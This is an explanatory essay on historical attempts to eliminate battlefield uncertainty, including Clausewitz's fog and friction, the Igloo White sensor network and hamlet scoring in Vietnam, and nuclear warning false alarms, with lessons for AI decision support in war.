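# Past attempts to remove battlefield uncertainty and what they mean for AI decision support

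## What is the fog of war, and what would it mean to remove it?

The fog of war is the uncertainty commanders face because information about the enemy, the terrain and their own forces is missing, late or false. Armies have always tried to reduce it with scouts, spies and maps. Since the 1950s some states, above all the United States, have tried to go further by connecting sensors to computers so that commanders could look up or calculate much of what they once had to judge. The latest attempt relies on artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems now advise on targets and intelligence, and *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) discusses their emerging use in decisions about whether to go to war.

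### Fog and friction

The image comes from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who died in 1831, though *The 'Fog of War' Is No Excuse*, in The Bulwark, notes that he never wrote the phrase "fog of war". In *On War*, he estimated that "clouds of great uncertainty" hide three-quarters of the things on which action in war depends. In a later chapter he compared the commander's view to twilight, in which fog or moonshine makes objects look bigger and stranger than they are. For example, a patrol might report ten tanks in a wood at dusk when it has seen six tanks and four fuel lorries, and all of them might have driven off by the time the message reaches headquarters.

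His other word was friction, meaning the accidents, errors and delays that make simple actions hard in war. "Everything is very simple in War," Clausewitz wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." His example is a battalion that arrives late, without any blunder or enemy action, because rain has turned a three-hour march into perhaps eight hours. He added that an army consists of individuals, and the least important of them can hold up the rest.

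Fog and friction make each other worse, but a machine helps more with fog. A tracking device on every vehicle would show the general that the battalion is five hours behind, but it would do nothing about the mud delaying it. This is one reason Barry Watts, an American defence analyst, treats friction as a lasting feature of war in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

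The fog of war covers several kinds of uncertainty. *The Nature of Command and Control*, a chapter of the US Marine Corps' 1996 manual on command, distinguishes three kinds of doubt: about the facts, about what to infer from them, and about which of many possible outcomes will follow. For judging machines, it helps to divide uncertainty slightly differently, into facts that nobody has observed, observations that are wrong or ambiguous, the choices of a thinking enemy, and one's own aims and the effects of one's own actions. Suppose a brigade commander has enough troops to hold one of two bridges, a northern and a southern, and expects an attack by morning.

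Some battlefield uncertainty is about facts that sensors can establish, such as whether there is a tank battalion in the wood across the river, which a drone could find out. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), who are sceptical about how much machines can take over, acknowledge in *Artificial Intelligence in War* that information technology has significantly improved battlefield awareness. The limit here is mostly time, because the enemy moves and facts go out of date while the staff collects more of them.

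The drone then sends back a picture of twelve shapes under camouflage nets. They may be tanks, lorries or inflatable decoys, so the commander does not know how much weight to give the picture. A different type of sensor may help, since a decoy that looks real may give off no heat. A computer can also compare the picture with far more images than an analyst could and estimate how likely each answer is. But agreement between sources can mislead. Clausewitz observed that contradictory reports at least make an officer suspicious, and that it is much worse when one false report confirms another and a third adds detail to both.

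The arithmetic supports him. If two scouts are each wrong one time in five, and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong only one time in twenty-five. If both are repeating the same rumour, they will both be wrong one time in five, and the second report adds confidence without adding information. A computer can do this calculation if it has correct information about which reports share a source. An enemy who plants decoys is trying to make separate reports wrong at the same time.

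An enemy commander may not have decided whether to attack in the north or the south, in which case there may be nothing to observe. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of uncertainty irreducible and explains it with a coin. Tossing a fair coin enough times will establish that it lands heads half the time, but won't help predict the next toss. The paper's military version is a game of rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who picks at random with equal odds, even the best predictor wins only one round in three on average.

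Roads, fuel, doctrine and habit narrow what real commanders are likely to do, which gives a computer some basis for predicting it. The best evidence for this among the older programmes comes from RAID, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes experiments in which the software estimated the goals, movements and deceptions of live human opponents during play. Participants told interviewers that it kept track of every small team and that single events did not distract it. This is real evidence against the view that an enemy's thinking cannot be calculated, but it comes from people close to the project and from play in an experiment. The project had left its main work on concealment and deception to the next phase. Outside an experiment, an opponent can also change the problem, and Goldfarb and Lindsay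 expect a clever adversary to try this once AI becomes good at solving a given one.

The remaining uncertainty is on the commander's own side, such as how many soldiers' lives the southern bridge is worth, and whether the purpose is to stop the enemy or to give civilians a day to leave. Sensors can't settle these questions, because the answers depend on what her superiors and her government want, and they may not agree. The effects of her actions are partly predictable. If she blows up the bridge, a computer can estimate the damage and the length of the enemy's detour, but it is much harder to predict how the town or an ally will react.

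Probasco and colleagues argue that software predicts reliably where physical laws are well understood and the data apply directly, and less reliably elsewhere. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land. Even weather forecasts, which rest on physics and enormous quantities of measurements, are reliable for only a week or so. Few of the tactical and operational models that do not rest on physics have been adequately validated. Clausewitz similarly argued that it is easier to find rules for conducting a battle than for deciding what use to make of it, and that the difficulty grows with rank and is greatest for the commander-in-chief.

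Removing the fog of war completely would require an enemy who cannot surprise and a government that always knows what it wants. Some officials write as if this were possible. A Russian government statement collected by Probasco and colleagues credits AI with the power of "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". Using a machine to detect what is there and sort good reports from bad is a more modest aim, and a reasonable one.

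### Prediction and judgment

Two terms from economics, prediction and judgment, make the division sharper. In *Prediction and Judgment*, published in the journal *International Security*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning lowers the cost of prediction and thereby raises the value of good data and clear judgment. Their 2020 essay defines prediction as filling in missing information from the information one has, so it covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting tomorrow's attack. It defines judgment as the specification of payoffs, meaning deciding what matters and how much to risk for it. A decision runs from data to prediction to judgment to action.

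The two bridges show how the parts fit together. Suppose a computer puts the chance of an attack at 70 percent in the north and 30 percent in the south, and that a defended bridge holds while an undefended one falls if attacked. The southern bridge carries the only road to the hospital, so the commander decides that losing it would be four times as bad as losing the northern one. If she defends the north, her expected loss is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2. If she defends the south, it is 0.7 × 1, or 0.7. She should therefore defend the south, even though an attack in the north is more likely, unless the chance of a northern attack rises above 80 percent.

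A better sensor can improve the 70 percent, which is a prediction, but not the four, which is a judgment. The example also shows why intelligent people believed in the programmes in this history. If the prediction rose to 100 percent, she would defend the bridge under attack and would not need the four to choose between them. Better knowledge can make some hard judgments unnecessary, but she would still have to judge whether either bridge is worth a battle.

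Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work by the same two ingredients:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals, set in advance | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

The upper left box matters most for automation. When someone can state in advance what to do in each case, a machine can apply that judgment to thousands of decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay think such cases are rare in combat. They argue from economics and military history rather than measurement, and they drew the boxes in 2020, before language models could draft a plan of attack, so the boundaries could change. In Georgia Tech's account of the 2022 article, Lindsay leaves open whether parts of judgment will one day be automated as prediction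 has been.

Software that identifies objects is also easier to check than software that assesses plans. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, that when software flags a tank, an operator can check the sensor data. There is no comparable way to check whether a plan will work. Even the outcome is a poor guide, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. It is therefore much easier to learn from experience how far to trust a machine that finds tanks than one that infers the enemy's intentions.

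### From sensor to commander

Information from the drone passes through a chain of people and equipment before it reaches the brigade commander. The Marine Corps manual describes the stages in its chapter *Command and Control Theory*. The drone's signal is raw data. Processing turns it into something a person can read, in this case a photograph. An analyst compares the photograph with other reports, weighs its reliability and writes "probable tanks, twelve", which the manual classes as knowledge. Understanding comes last, when the commander works out why the tanks are there and what they make possible.

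Each link delays the information and distorts it a little. According to the manual, people who see something for themselves also have a feel for how sure they are, and this rarely gets passed up the chain. The analyst's "probable" may have been dropped by the time the tanks appear as twelve neat symbols on a screen, and information on an impressive display looks especially reliable.

That screen is often a common operating picture, a shared, regularly updated map with symbols showing where friendly and enemy forces are believed to be. It gives a commander the view from above, but not the two other views the manual says commanders need: a close one of what their own troops are going through and an imagined one through the enemy commander's eyes.

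A decision-support system is a computer system that gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations but leaves the formal decision to them. It sits between the sensors and the commander. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees, although American air-defence computers did a similar job in the late 1950s. Many are simple, and in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) give the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Others help to identify targets, match weapons to them or compare courses of action.

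Over time these systems have moved from processing data towards doing the analyst's work, and now beyond it. In 1996 the Marine Corps wrote that no artificial intelligence of the time was capable of judgment. The systems Pfaff discusses propose plans and interpret enemy intent, and he expects people to spend less effort assembling a picture of the battlefield and more on deciding what it means. The commander still signs the order, but she now chooses among options that software has already selected. For this reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues do not assume that "support" always strengthens the person it is meant to help.

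### The search for certainty

People tried to calculate war before there were computers. Theorists in Clausewitz's day tried to derive strategy from superior numbers, or from the angle between an army and its supply base. Clausewitz thought the results were useless as rules. He complained that "they strive after determinate quantities, whilst in War all is undetermined," and that they considered only one side's actions, ignoring how the enemy would respond.

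In *Command in War* (1985), the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld follows commanders from antiquity to Vietnam and finds one constant, "an endless quest for certainty" (quoted in an Australian Army journal article, *To What Extent Has the Theory and Practice of Military Command Changed*). They wanted to be certain about the enemy's state and intentions and about everything else around them. The telegraph, the radio and the helicopter each gave them new possibilities and new limitations. Archambault (2015), a US Army officer who reread the book before taking command of a battalion, concluded from it that successful commanders were those who understood what their technology could not do. He also concluded that a growing flow of information leads to more specialists, and with them a tendency to make every decision centrally.

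Van Creveld saw only two ways for an organisation to cope when it lacks the information for a task. It can process more information, or it can reorganise itself and the task to need less. For most fighting, the Marine Corps manual recommends the second approach, in which commanders tell subordinates the purpose and let the people on the spot decide. The programmes in this history relied heavily on the first. McMaster (2003), then a US Army lieutenant colonel, identified their common premise in *Crack in the Foundation*, a paper dated two days before Baghdad fell. Planners had assumed that information technology would lift the fog and give American forces a very high degree of certainty, and he judged this assumption unfounded.

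A project counts here as an attempt to remove the fog of war if its backers promised sensing and computation good enough to replace much of command judgment, meaning a responsible person's decision about what to do when the facts do not settle it. An ordinary radar or a better radio does not qualify. The starting point is SAGE, a network of radars and computers for American air defence. Volmar (2019) shows in *The Computer in the Garbage Can* that most of nearly two dozen later command systems descended from it. The idea has persisted. According to *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, similar schemes appeared almost as soon as Strategic Computing, a Pentagon programme of the 1980s, had faded out.

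- Late 1950s: SAGE, followed by computers for nuclear command and warning
- 1968–1973: Igloo White, the American sensor network on the Ho Chi Minh Trail
- 1983–1993: Strategic Computing
- Mid-1990s: dominant battlespace knowledge, the American goal of knowing nearly everything of military importance in an area
- 1999–2009: Future Combat Systems, the US Army's networked force
- 2006 and 2023: Israel's surveillance systems, in Lebanon and at the Gaza border
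- From 2017: Project Maven and the AI systems that followed it

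## What did sensors and computers tell American commanders in Vietnam?

In Vietnam the United States tried to find the enemy with sensors and computers and to measure its own progress with statistics. The sensors often showed correctly that trucks were moving along a particular road. They helped much less in determining how many trucks the bombs destroyed or whether North Vietnam could bear the loss. The statistics, which included counts of enemy dead and security scores for villages, also contained real information. But many of the people who supplied them had a stake in the results, and planners acted on score differences that meant very little.

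### The McNamara Line

Communist North Vietnam was supporting an insurgency in South Vietnam, whose fighters the Americans called the Viet Cong. Men and supplies went south on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, footpaths and rivers through the jungle of southern Laos. American aircraft had bombed the North since early 1965 to make its government give up. By 1966 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, no longer believed the bombing would work.

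He took up a proposal by Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, for a 160-mile barrier of mines, wire and ditches across Vietnam and Laos. That summer he asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon, to study it. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Igloo White* (2004), they reported that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on the North's ability to support the war in the South. They recommended one barrier against people, just below the demilitarised zone between the two Vietnams, and another against vehicles on the Trail in Laos. They thought most of the parts already existed and the system might be in place about a year after approval.

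*The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the US Air Force's official history of the campaign, describes how the barrier in Laos was supposed to work. Aircraft would scatter harmless mines the size of an aspirin that made a noise under a boot or a tyre. Microphones adapted from submarine hunting would pick up the noise, and an aircraft overhead would relay it to a control centre. The centre would have each microphone's location, so it could send bombers to the spot. The Jasons estimated the cost at perhaps $800 million, excluding the aircraft, while McNamara gave President Lyndon Johnson an estimate of about $1 billion.

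The Jasons warned that the enemy might trick the sensors, sweep the mines, build shelters, bring in anti-aircraft guns and find unwatched routes, and almost all of this happened.

Most senior commanders in the Pacific opposed the project. McNamara appointed a general to build it before the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied to his request for comments. William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, called the project "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical". He objected that no fence, electronic or otherwise, works without soldiers who can fire on the people crossing it.

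He was more or less right about the part along the demilitarised zone. North Vietnamese artillery disrupted construction, and the "McNamara Line" shrank to four bases. The part in Laos, which the Air Force ran under the name Igloo White, began operating in December 1967. Within two months the Americans had diverted its sensors to Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base near the border.

The sensors had their clearest success at Khe Sanh, where they tracked the besieging troops well enough to direct air strikes and artillery at them. Even the Marines, who had disliked the barrier, acknowledged this. But a siege is an easy case for sensors, because the enemy has to come to a known place. While American attention was on Khe Sanh, other communist units moved into position around the cities of South Vietnam. At the end of January 1968 they attacked all over the country in the Tet offensive.

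### From a sensor to a strike

Aircraft dropped the sensors on Laos in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string would survive. Some hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes and picked up sound. Others stuck in the ground like darts and detected vibration, leaving only an antenna that looked like weeds showing. The Air & Space Forces Association puts the network at some 20,000 sensors. This is probably the total for the whole programme, since the batteries ran down within weeks. Nalty counts at most about 700 in the field at any one time in the dry season of 1969–70, and a little over 800 in the next.

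The sensors' signals were too weak to reach the control centre at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand, so relay aircraft circled around the clock and passed them on to two IBM 360-65 computers, the most powerful then available. The early system lost 40 to 60 percent of the data on the way. By early 1969 the loss had fallen to about 17 percent, according to *Igloo White* (Caine, 1970), a report that an Air Force major wrote during the campaign.

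Every five minutes the computer printed a sheet showing how often each sensor had gone off in each of the last 40 minutes. A single sensor going off meant little, because wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs, could trigger it. If neighbouring sensors went off one after another, the analyst inferred a convoy, and a colleague might listen for engines on one of the microphones. The analyst could work out the convoy's speed from the timing. If two sensors 500 metres apart went off two minutes apart, the convoy was travelling at 15 kilometres an hour and would reach a bend five kilometres further on in 20 minutes, unless it stopped or turned off.

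From November 1969, two officers at Nakhon Phanom used a screen on which a line they called the "worm" moved along a map of the road at the calculated speed. They used it to tell pilots when to bomb a point chosen in advance. The lead aircraft usually dropped cluster bombs, which covered an area about 3,000 feet long and 2,200 feet wide.

Nobody in this chain had seen a truck. General William Evans, who was in charge of sensors for the Air Force, acknowledged at a Pentagon briefing in February 1971 that "we are not bombing a precise point on the ground." He explained that the bombs covered the zone in which the trucks were known to be. "Known" overstated what was an inference from vibrations, although the inference was often good. In November 1969 the Air Force compared the analysts' counts with what airborne controllers had seen. Caine reports that the numbers were very close, with a slight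 tendency to overcount large convoys. The Air Force was checking its own system, and it could check only roads that had sensors. Even so, the result is good evidence that sensors could reduce the first of the uncertainties described earlier, the one about facts that nobody has observed.

In the first dry-season campaign, sensor data contributed to about 39 percent of the targets attacked and about a quarter of the trucks reported destroyed or damaged. Pilots, photographs and other sources supplied the rest. The most effective aircraft against trucks was the AC-130, a gunship that found most of its targets itself, using television and infrared cameras.

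### How the North Vietnamese adapted

The North Vietnamese knew about the sensors almost from the start. Dinh Duc Thieu, the general in charge of their logistics, said they could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the aircraft came in less steeply and whatever it released appeared to take longer to fall. Once they knew roughly where a sensor was, they could avoid it, find and destroy it, or leave it in place and feed it false signals, perhaps by playing a recording of truck noises. They also drove animals up the trail, and they hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the "people sniffer", an American sensor that detected the smell of sweat and urine.

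New roads probably mattered more than these tricks. At the peak of the bombing the North Vietnamese were still building a mile or two of road every day, and the Air & Space Forces Association notes that Igloo White missed entire routes. Sensors could be dropped beside a road only after someone had discovered it, and the network may eventually have reached 12,000 miles. For nearly three years the Air Force laid strings of sensors along individual roads, and drivers often got past them on new cut-offs. In late 1970 it began laying them in bands across whole valleys.

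The other countermeasures exploited the way the aircraft operated. Many sensor strings lay close to anti-aircraft guns, and the F-4 jets that dropped them had to fly straight, level and low. After gunners shot down two F-4s, the Air Force temporarily stopped planting sensors near two main passes into Laos and around the depots at Tchepone. The North Vietnamese also learned the American timetable. The daytime fighter-bombers went home in the late afternoon, around the time their ground crews changed shift, and the gunships waited for darkness, so convoys ran between the two.

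The sensors could detect almost none of the fuel that the North Vietnamese floated down rivers in drums or piped through the mountain passes. Men on foot were just as hard to detect, because a standard seismic sensor picked up footsteps from at most 165 feet away under ideal conditions and about 100 feet in the rain forest. The Jasons had wanted a barrier against soldiers as well as trucks, but for most of its operation Igloo White was a system for finding trucks.

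In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, some of which had come all the way down the Trail undetected. The sensors had registered a big drop in truck traffic since January. This may well have been accurate, because the men and supplies had already massed near the border by the time of the attack. A drop in traffic could mean either that the bombing was working or that the enemy had finished moving its supplies.

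### How many trucks did the bombs destroy?

The Seventh Air Force, which directed the strikes, reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after that. Others did not believe it. Staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote in April 1971 that most American officials, including Air Force officers, took off about 30 percent. They added that the claims for the last year greatly exceeded the number of trucks that the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that took off 75 percent, which the Air & Space Forces Association calls arbitrary. Applied to all three seasons, the discounts give very different wars:

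| Dry season | Air Force claim | Less 30 percent | Less 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

The Air Force's own estimates of the enemy's fleet also make the claims hard to accept. The claims for 1970–71 totaled 20,926 trucks destroyed or damaged in 203 days, or about 103 a day. At the end of that season, analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated that the North Vietnamese had about 3,375 trucks in southern Laos at any given time. At the claimed rate, bombs would have destroyed or damaged the equivalent of the entire fleet every 33 days, or six times in the season, yet the traffic kept moving. Repeat hits on damaged trucks that had returned to the road explain some of the discrepancy. William Momyer, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force, later remarked that claims had at times been twice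 the enemy's whole inventory.

The underlying problem was battle damage assessment, estimating what a strike had hit and with what effect. Bombs fell on jungle at night, often under cloud. Up to mid-January 1970, the crews who bombed on directions from the screen at Nakhon Phanom saw no result in 64 percent of their strikes. On one night that month they made 23 attacks and reported four fires and one silenced gun. Photographs later showed 19 destroyed trucks, but nobody could establish who had hit them. General Alton Slay, the Seventh Air Force's deputy chief of staff for operations, did not think anyone could prove that this technique had killed "a single truck".

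Gunship crews had better evidence. They made 12,741 of the claims in 1970–71 and tried to videotape their attacks. But fires and explosions blinded the cameras, and analysts could use the tapes to confirm no more than half of the reported hits. A hit also did not necessarily destroy the truck. One wing commander insisted that his crews claimed a kill only if the truck blew up or burned, but the commander of a special operations unit suspected that airborne controllers were telling their superiors "what they want to hear".

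Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, has partly defended the Air Force's claims about how many trucks it destroyed in Laos. He found that they roughly matched the number of trucks that North Vietnam imported from its allies. He did not think this proved the claims, only that there was no gross discrepancy that would discredit them at first sight. The comparison is reasonable because a country that loses trucks has to replace them. However, according to Nalty, truck imports stayed below 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970 and jumped only in 1971. Total North Vietnamese imports almost tripled that year, far more than was needed to replace losses on the Trail, so the new trucks may have been for the coming invasion. The import figures are consistent with Mark's reading, but also with the claims being far too high.

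Truck kills were only an indirect measure of what mattered, how much cargo got through. For 1970–71 the Seventh Air Force reported that 60,158 tons had entered Laos and that only 11.7 percent had got through, because bombing had destroyed the rest or forced the enemy to use it up on the way. Momyer later thought that about a quarter had reached the troops in South Vietnam. Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon office that analysed the war, concluded that more than two-thirds of the cargo that started down the Trail over the whole campaign had arrived. George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, thought that air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the enemy's logistics. These estimates cover different periods and do not measure quite the same thing, but after four years of constant surveillance they should have been closer.

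The figures also changed as they moved up the chain of command. In early 1971 South Vietnamese troops invaded Laos to cut the Trail near Tchepone. The American headquarters in Saigon estimated that the invasion reduced traffic south of the town by 20 percent. President Richard Nixon had at first believed the drop was 50 percent, and then told a television interviewer that it was "perhaps 75 percent". After the troops withdrew, the sensors detected slightly more southbound traffic than when the invasion began.

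The best argument for the campaign is that North Vietnam launched no major offensive in the South in the spring of 1971, when American forces were leaving. Momyer took this as proof that the bombing had left it short of supplies. Herman Gilster, a former operations analyst for the Seventh Air Force, later argued that the flow of supplies had fallen sharply and that Hanoi might have attacked in 1972 because its stocks were running down. The opposite explanation is that Hanoi had enough supplies and was waiting for the Americans to leave. A Pentagon review group considered both explanations and could not decide between them. Sensors on the roads in Laos could not settle the dispute because it was about Hanoi's intentions.

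Nalty concludes that the campaign did no more than inconvenience North Vietnam. The surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion, and laser-guided bombs and aircraft modifications cost another $450 million. Running it all cost about $200 million a year.

### The body count

South Vietnam had no front line by which to measure progress. American strategy aimed instead at a "crossover point", at which the Viet Cong would lose fighters through death and desertion faster than they could recruit new ones. This made the "body count" of enemy dead one of the most important figures of the war. The military's other preferred measures mostly tracked American effort. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2017) lists the Army's as days of large operations, ammunition fired and the ratio of enemy to American deaths. The Air Force preferred sorties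 flown and tons of bombs dropped.

The idea of a crossover point was coherent, but the body count was a poor measure of progress towards it. Many Viet Cong were part-time fighters who lived in their own villages and looked like everybody else. If a unit reported twenty enemy dead and eight of them were farmers, the count overstated enemy losses by eight, and some of the farmers' relatives might then join the insurgents. Dell and Querubin treat wartime Viet Cong casualty figures with caution because the figures mixed civilians with insurgents and were exaggerated.

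Judging commanders by the body count also gave them a reason not to ask whether the dead were enemy fighters. A 1970 report by the Army's general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation that the body count was encouraging troops to break the rules on when they could open fire. In a later survey of generals who had commanded troops in Vietnam, only 19 percent said that the whole chain of command had followed those rules carefully before the public learned of the My Lai massacre in November 1969.

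### Scoring the hamlets

McNamara came to the Pentagon from the Ford Motor Company and brought analysts who believed in measurement. In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System to grade the security of hamlets, the small settlements that made up a village. At first, an American adviser in each district gave every hamlet a grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure).

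These grades were in use when the Tet offensive began. Late in 1967, Johnson had brought Westmoreland home to encourage the public, and Westmoreland suggested that the war might be won within two years. An adviser could grade a hamlet honestly without detecting the coming offensive, because the grade described how the hamlet looked to the adviser at the time, and the attackers were moving against the cities. Two studies in 1968 found that the letter grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets.

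The advisers also had a reason to give generous ratings, because they were in effect grading their own districts. David Donovan, who watched the process during his tour, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers filled in the forms hastily or passed them to subordinates, and gave more favorable answers over time to show progress.

The Pentagon's remedy was to take judgment out of the grading. From July 1969 advisers no longer chose a letter but answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and some quarterly, after visits and interviews in the hamlets. A computer then worked out the grade. It started by treating all five grades as equally likely and adjusted the probabilities with each answer. Suppose the designers believed that guerrillas collect taxes in 5 percent of A hamlets, 10 percent of B, 30 percent of C, 60 percent of D and 80 percent of E. If the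 adviser reports that guerrillas are collecting taxes, the chance that this is an E hamlet rises from 20 to 43 percent, and the chance that it is an A hamlet falls from 20 to 3 percent. With five points for an A and one for an E, the hamlet's expected score is 1.92, which the computer would round to 2, or D.

The computer did this for 19 groups of questions, such as those on guerrilla activity, and then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade. This was a sensible way to combine evidence, but the probabilities still depended on human judgment. Military officers supplied them in a survey, where they were told that they had been selected to help design "a Bayesian processor". Their answers varied widely. The designers dropped the most extreme ones and averaged the rest.

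Rounding then threw away much of what the computer had calculated. If a hamlet scored 4.7 on one group of questions and 4.49 on another, the computer rounded these to 5 and 4, averaged them, rounded down and printed a B. If the second score had been 4.5, it would have printed an A. Planners saw only the letter, so they could not tell when two hamlets with different grades were a hundredth of a point apart on one group of questions.

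### What the bombing did

Officers scheduled more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam without real-time intelligence, mostly to fill quotas set in advance, and a hamlet's grade was one of the things they considered. Dell and Querubin realised that this had created something close to an experiment. Hamlets just above and just below a cut-off were practically the same, but those just below it had a worse grade and were more likely to be bombed. If the two groups differed afterwards, the bombing was probably the cause.

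The computer had never output the unrounded scores, so the two economists rebuilt them. They found the probability tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. The answers to the questions were on magnetic tapes that survived because of a subpoena in a lawsuit involving IBM. Their reconstruction reproduces every rounded score on the tapes. They used each hamlet once, when its score first came near a cut-off, and compared hamlets just above a cut-off with hamlets just below.

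The comparison depends on the hamlets being alike beforehand, and they were. A trial in 1969 also provided a check, because the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to the planners. Being just below a cut-off made no difference during that trial.

Bombing strengthened the insurgency. Compared with no strikes, the average amount of bombing raised the probability that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points; the sample average was 38 percent. It raised the probability that the Viet Cong's political organisation was active by 25 points, and that of an attack on local forces, officials or civilians by 9 points. Bombing also weakened the government. The probability that it collected taxes fell by 25 points, that of access to primary school by 16 points, and that of participation in non-communist organisations by 13 points.

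The system also created a feedback loop. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its grade in the next quarter, and the lower grade made further bombing more likely. To a planner who saw only the grades, the area would have seemed to be deteriorating and in need of more air power.

The study's estimates apply only to hamlets that were bombed because of their grade. Where planners had detailed intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whatever its grade, and the study cannot measure the effects of those strikes. The main record of bombing combines air and artillery fire near populated areas, but Dell and Querubin find no sign that the grades affected ground troops, so they attribute the effect mainly to aircraft. The system also collected no data on hamlets under Viet Cong control, about 3 percent of the monthly records. The findings do not apply to the bombing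 of the Trail in Laos.

A second comparison in the same article supports the same conclusion, though the evidence is weaker. The Marines and the Army commanded neighbouring regions, and the Marines relied less on firepower and more on small units living in the villages. Hamlets just on the Marines' side of the boundary suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there viewed the Americans and their own government more favourably. Other differences between the two services may explain part of these results.

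### Were the scores worthless?

Much of the study's evidence comes from the same questionnaires that Donovan thought unreliable. Advisers might have reported fewer guerrillas after a strike to show that bombing worked, or more to justify the next one. Dell and Querubin respond that military records and opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers show similar patterns. They also point out that the grades tended to get worse over the period they study, which would be surprising if advisers everywhere were inflating them.

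Their overall view is that the data were noisy but reasonable, and that large changes in a hamlet's score went together with real changes in its security. This seems right, and it makes the way planners used the scores look worse. The computer's scores separated safe hamlets from dangerous ones fairly well, but they did not show whether bombing the dangerous ones would help. Nobody had used the computer to study that question, although the quarterly answers contained evidence on it. The historian Gregory Daddis likewise blames overreliance on summary figures without careful thought about their policy implications, not a lack of effort by the people who collected them.

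Statisticians are still studying the 1969 scoring rules. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023) investigates whether the military could have improved them with data it already had during the war. Robert Komer, who had run the pacification programme that collected the answers, wrote in 1970 that the full exploitation of the system "may have to be left to the academic community".

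## What happened when computers were used to warn of nuclear attack?

Computers that watched for a nuclear attack gave false alarms, as the sensors in Laos did when frogs set them off. A false alarm in Laos usually wasted some bombs, but acting on a false nuclear warning could have killed hundreds of millions of people. Each time, people recognised the error within minutes, usually because other instruments detected no attack. The Soviet Union also tried to calculate whether the United States was likely to attack, and historians still disagree about how much anyone in Moscow relied on the result.

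The US Air Force built SAGE, its air-defence network of the late 1950s, to stop Soviet bombers, an easier task than warning of missiles. Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to large computers, which combined them into tracks and calculated a course for fighters to meet each intruder. A bomber needed hours to reach its target, and a fighter pilot could go and look at it first. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour, and a pilot can't inspect it in flight. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in 1957, a year before the first SAGE centre opened.

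According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), radars gave the United States about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack by the early 1960s, and satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust later raised this to 25 or 30. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a false report of a missile attack. In 1972 the North American warning centre, NORAD, began linking the instruments through computers at its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado.

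### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to a later National Security Archive posting. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the pattern matched an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The pattern was realistic because it came from software written to imitate such a strike. The software was for testing NORAD's computers, and its output had somehow crossed into the live display, though newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how the output had crossed over.

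The same attack appeared at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. One computer was feeding all three command posts, so their agreement was not strong evidence of an attack. In *False Alarm*, a memo to President Jimmy Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that the system was designed to pass such warnings on automatically and had done so properly.

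Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), which adds that satellites had not confirmed the attack after six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. The officers could not have learned this from their screens, because the simulation was realistic. They needed evidence that had not passed through the same computer, and the satellites and radars provided it.

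### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD's computers routinely sent the other command posts messages giving the number of missiles launched, which was normally 000. On 3 June 1980 some of the zeros turned into twos, and officers saw reports of 2, and then 200, missiles on their way from submarines. The Pentagon traced the error to a failed chip that cost 46 cents. It also blamed the design of the messages, in which a wrong digit could turn a routine report into an alarm.

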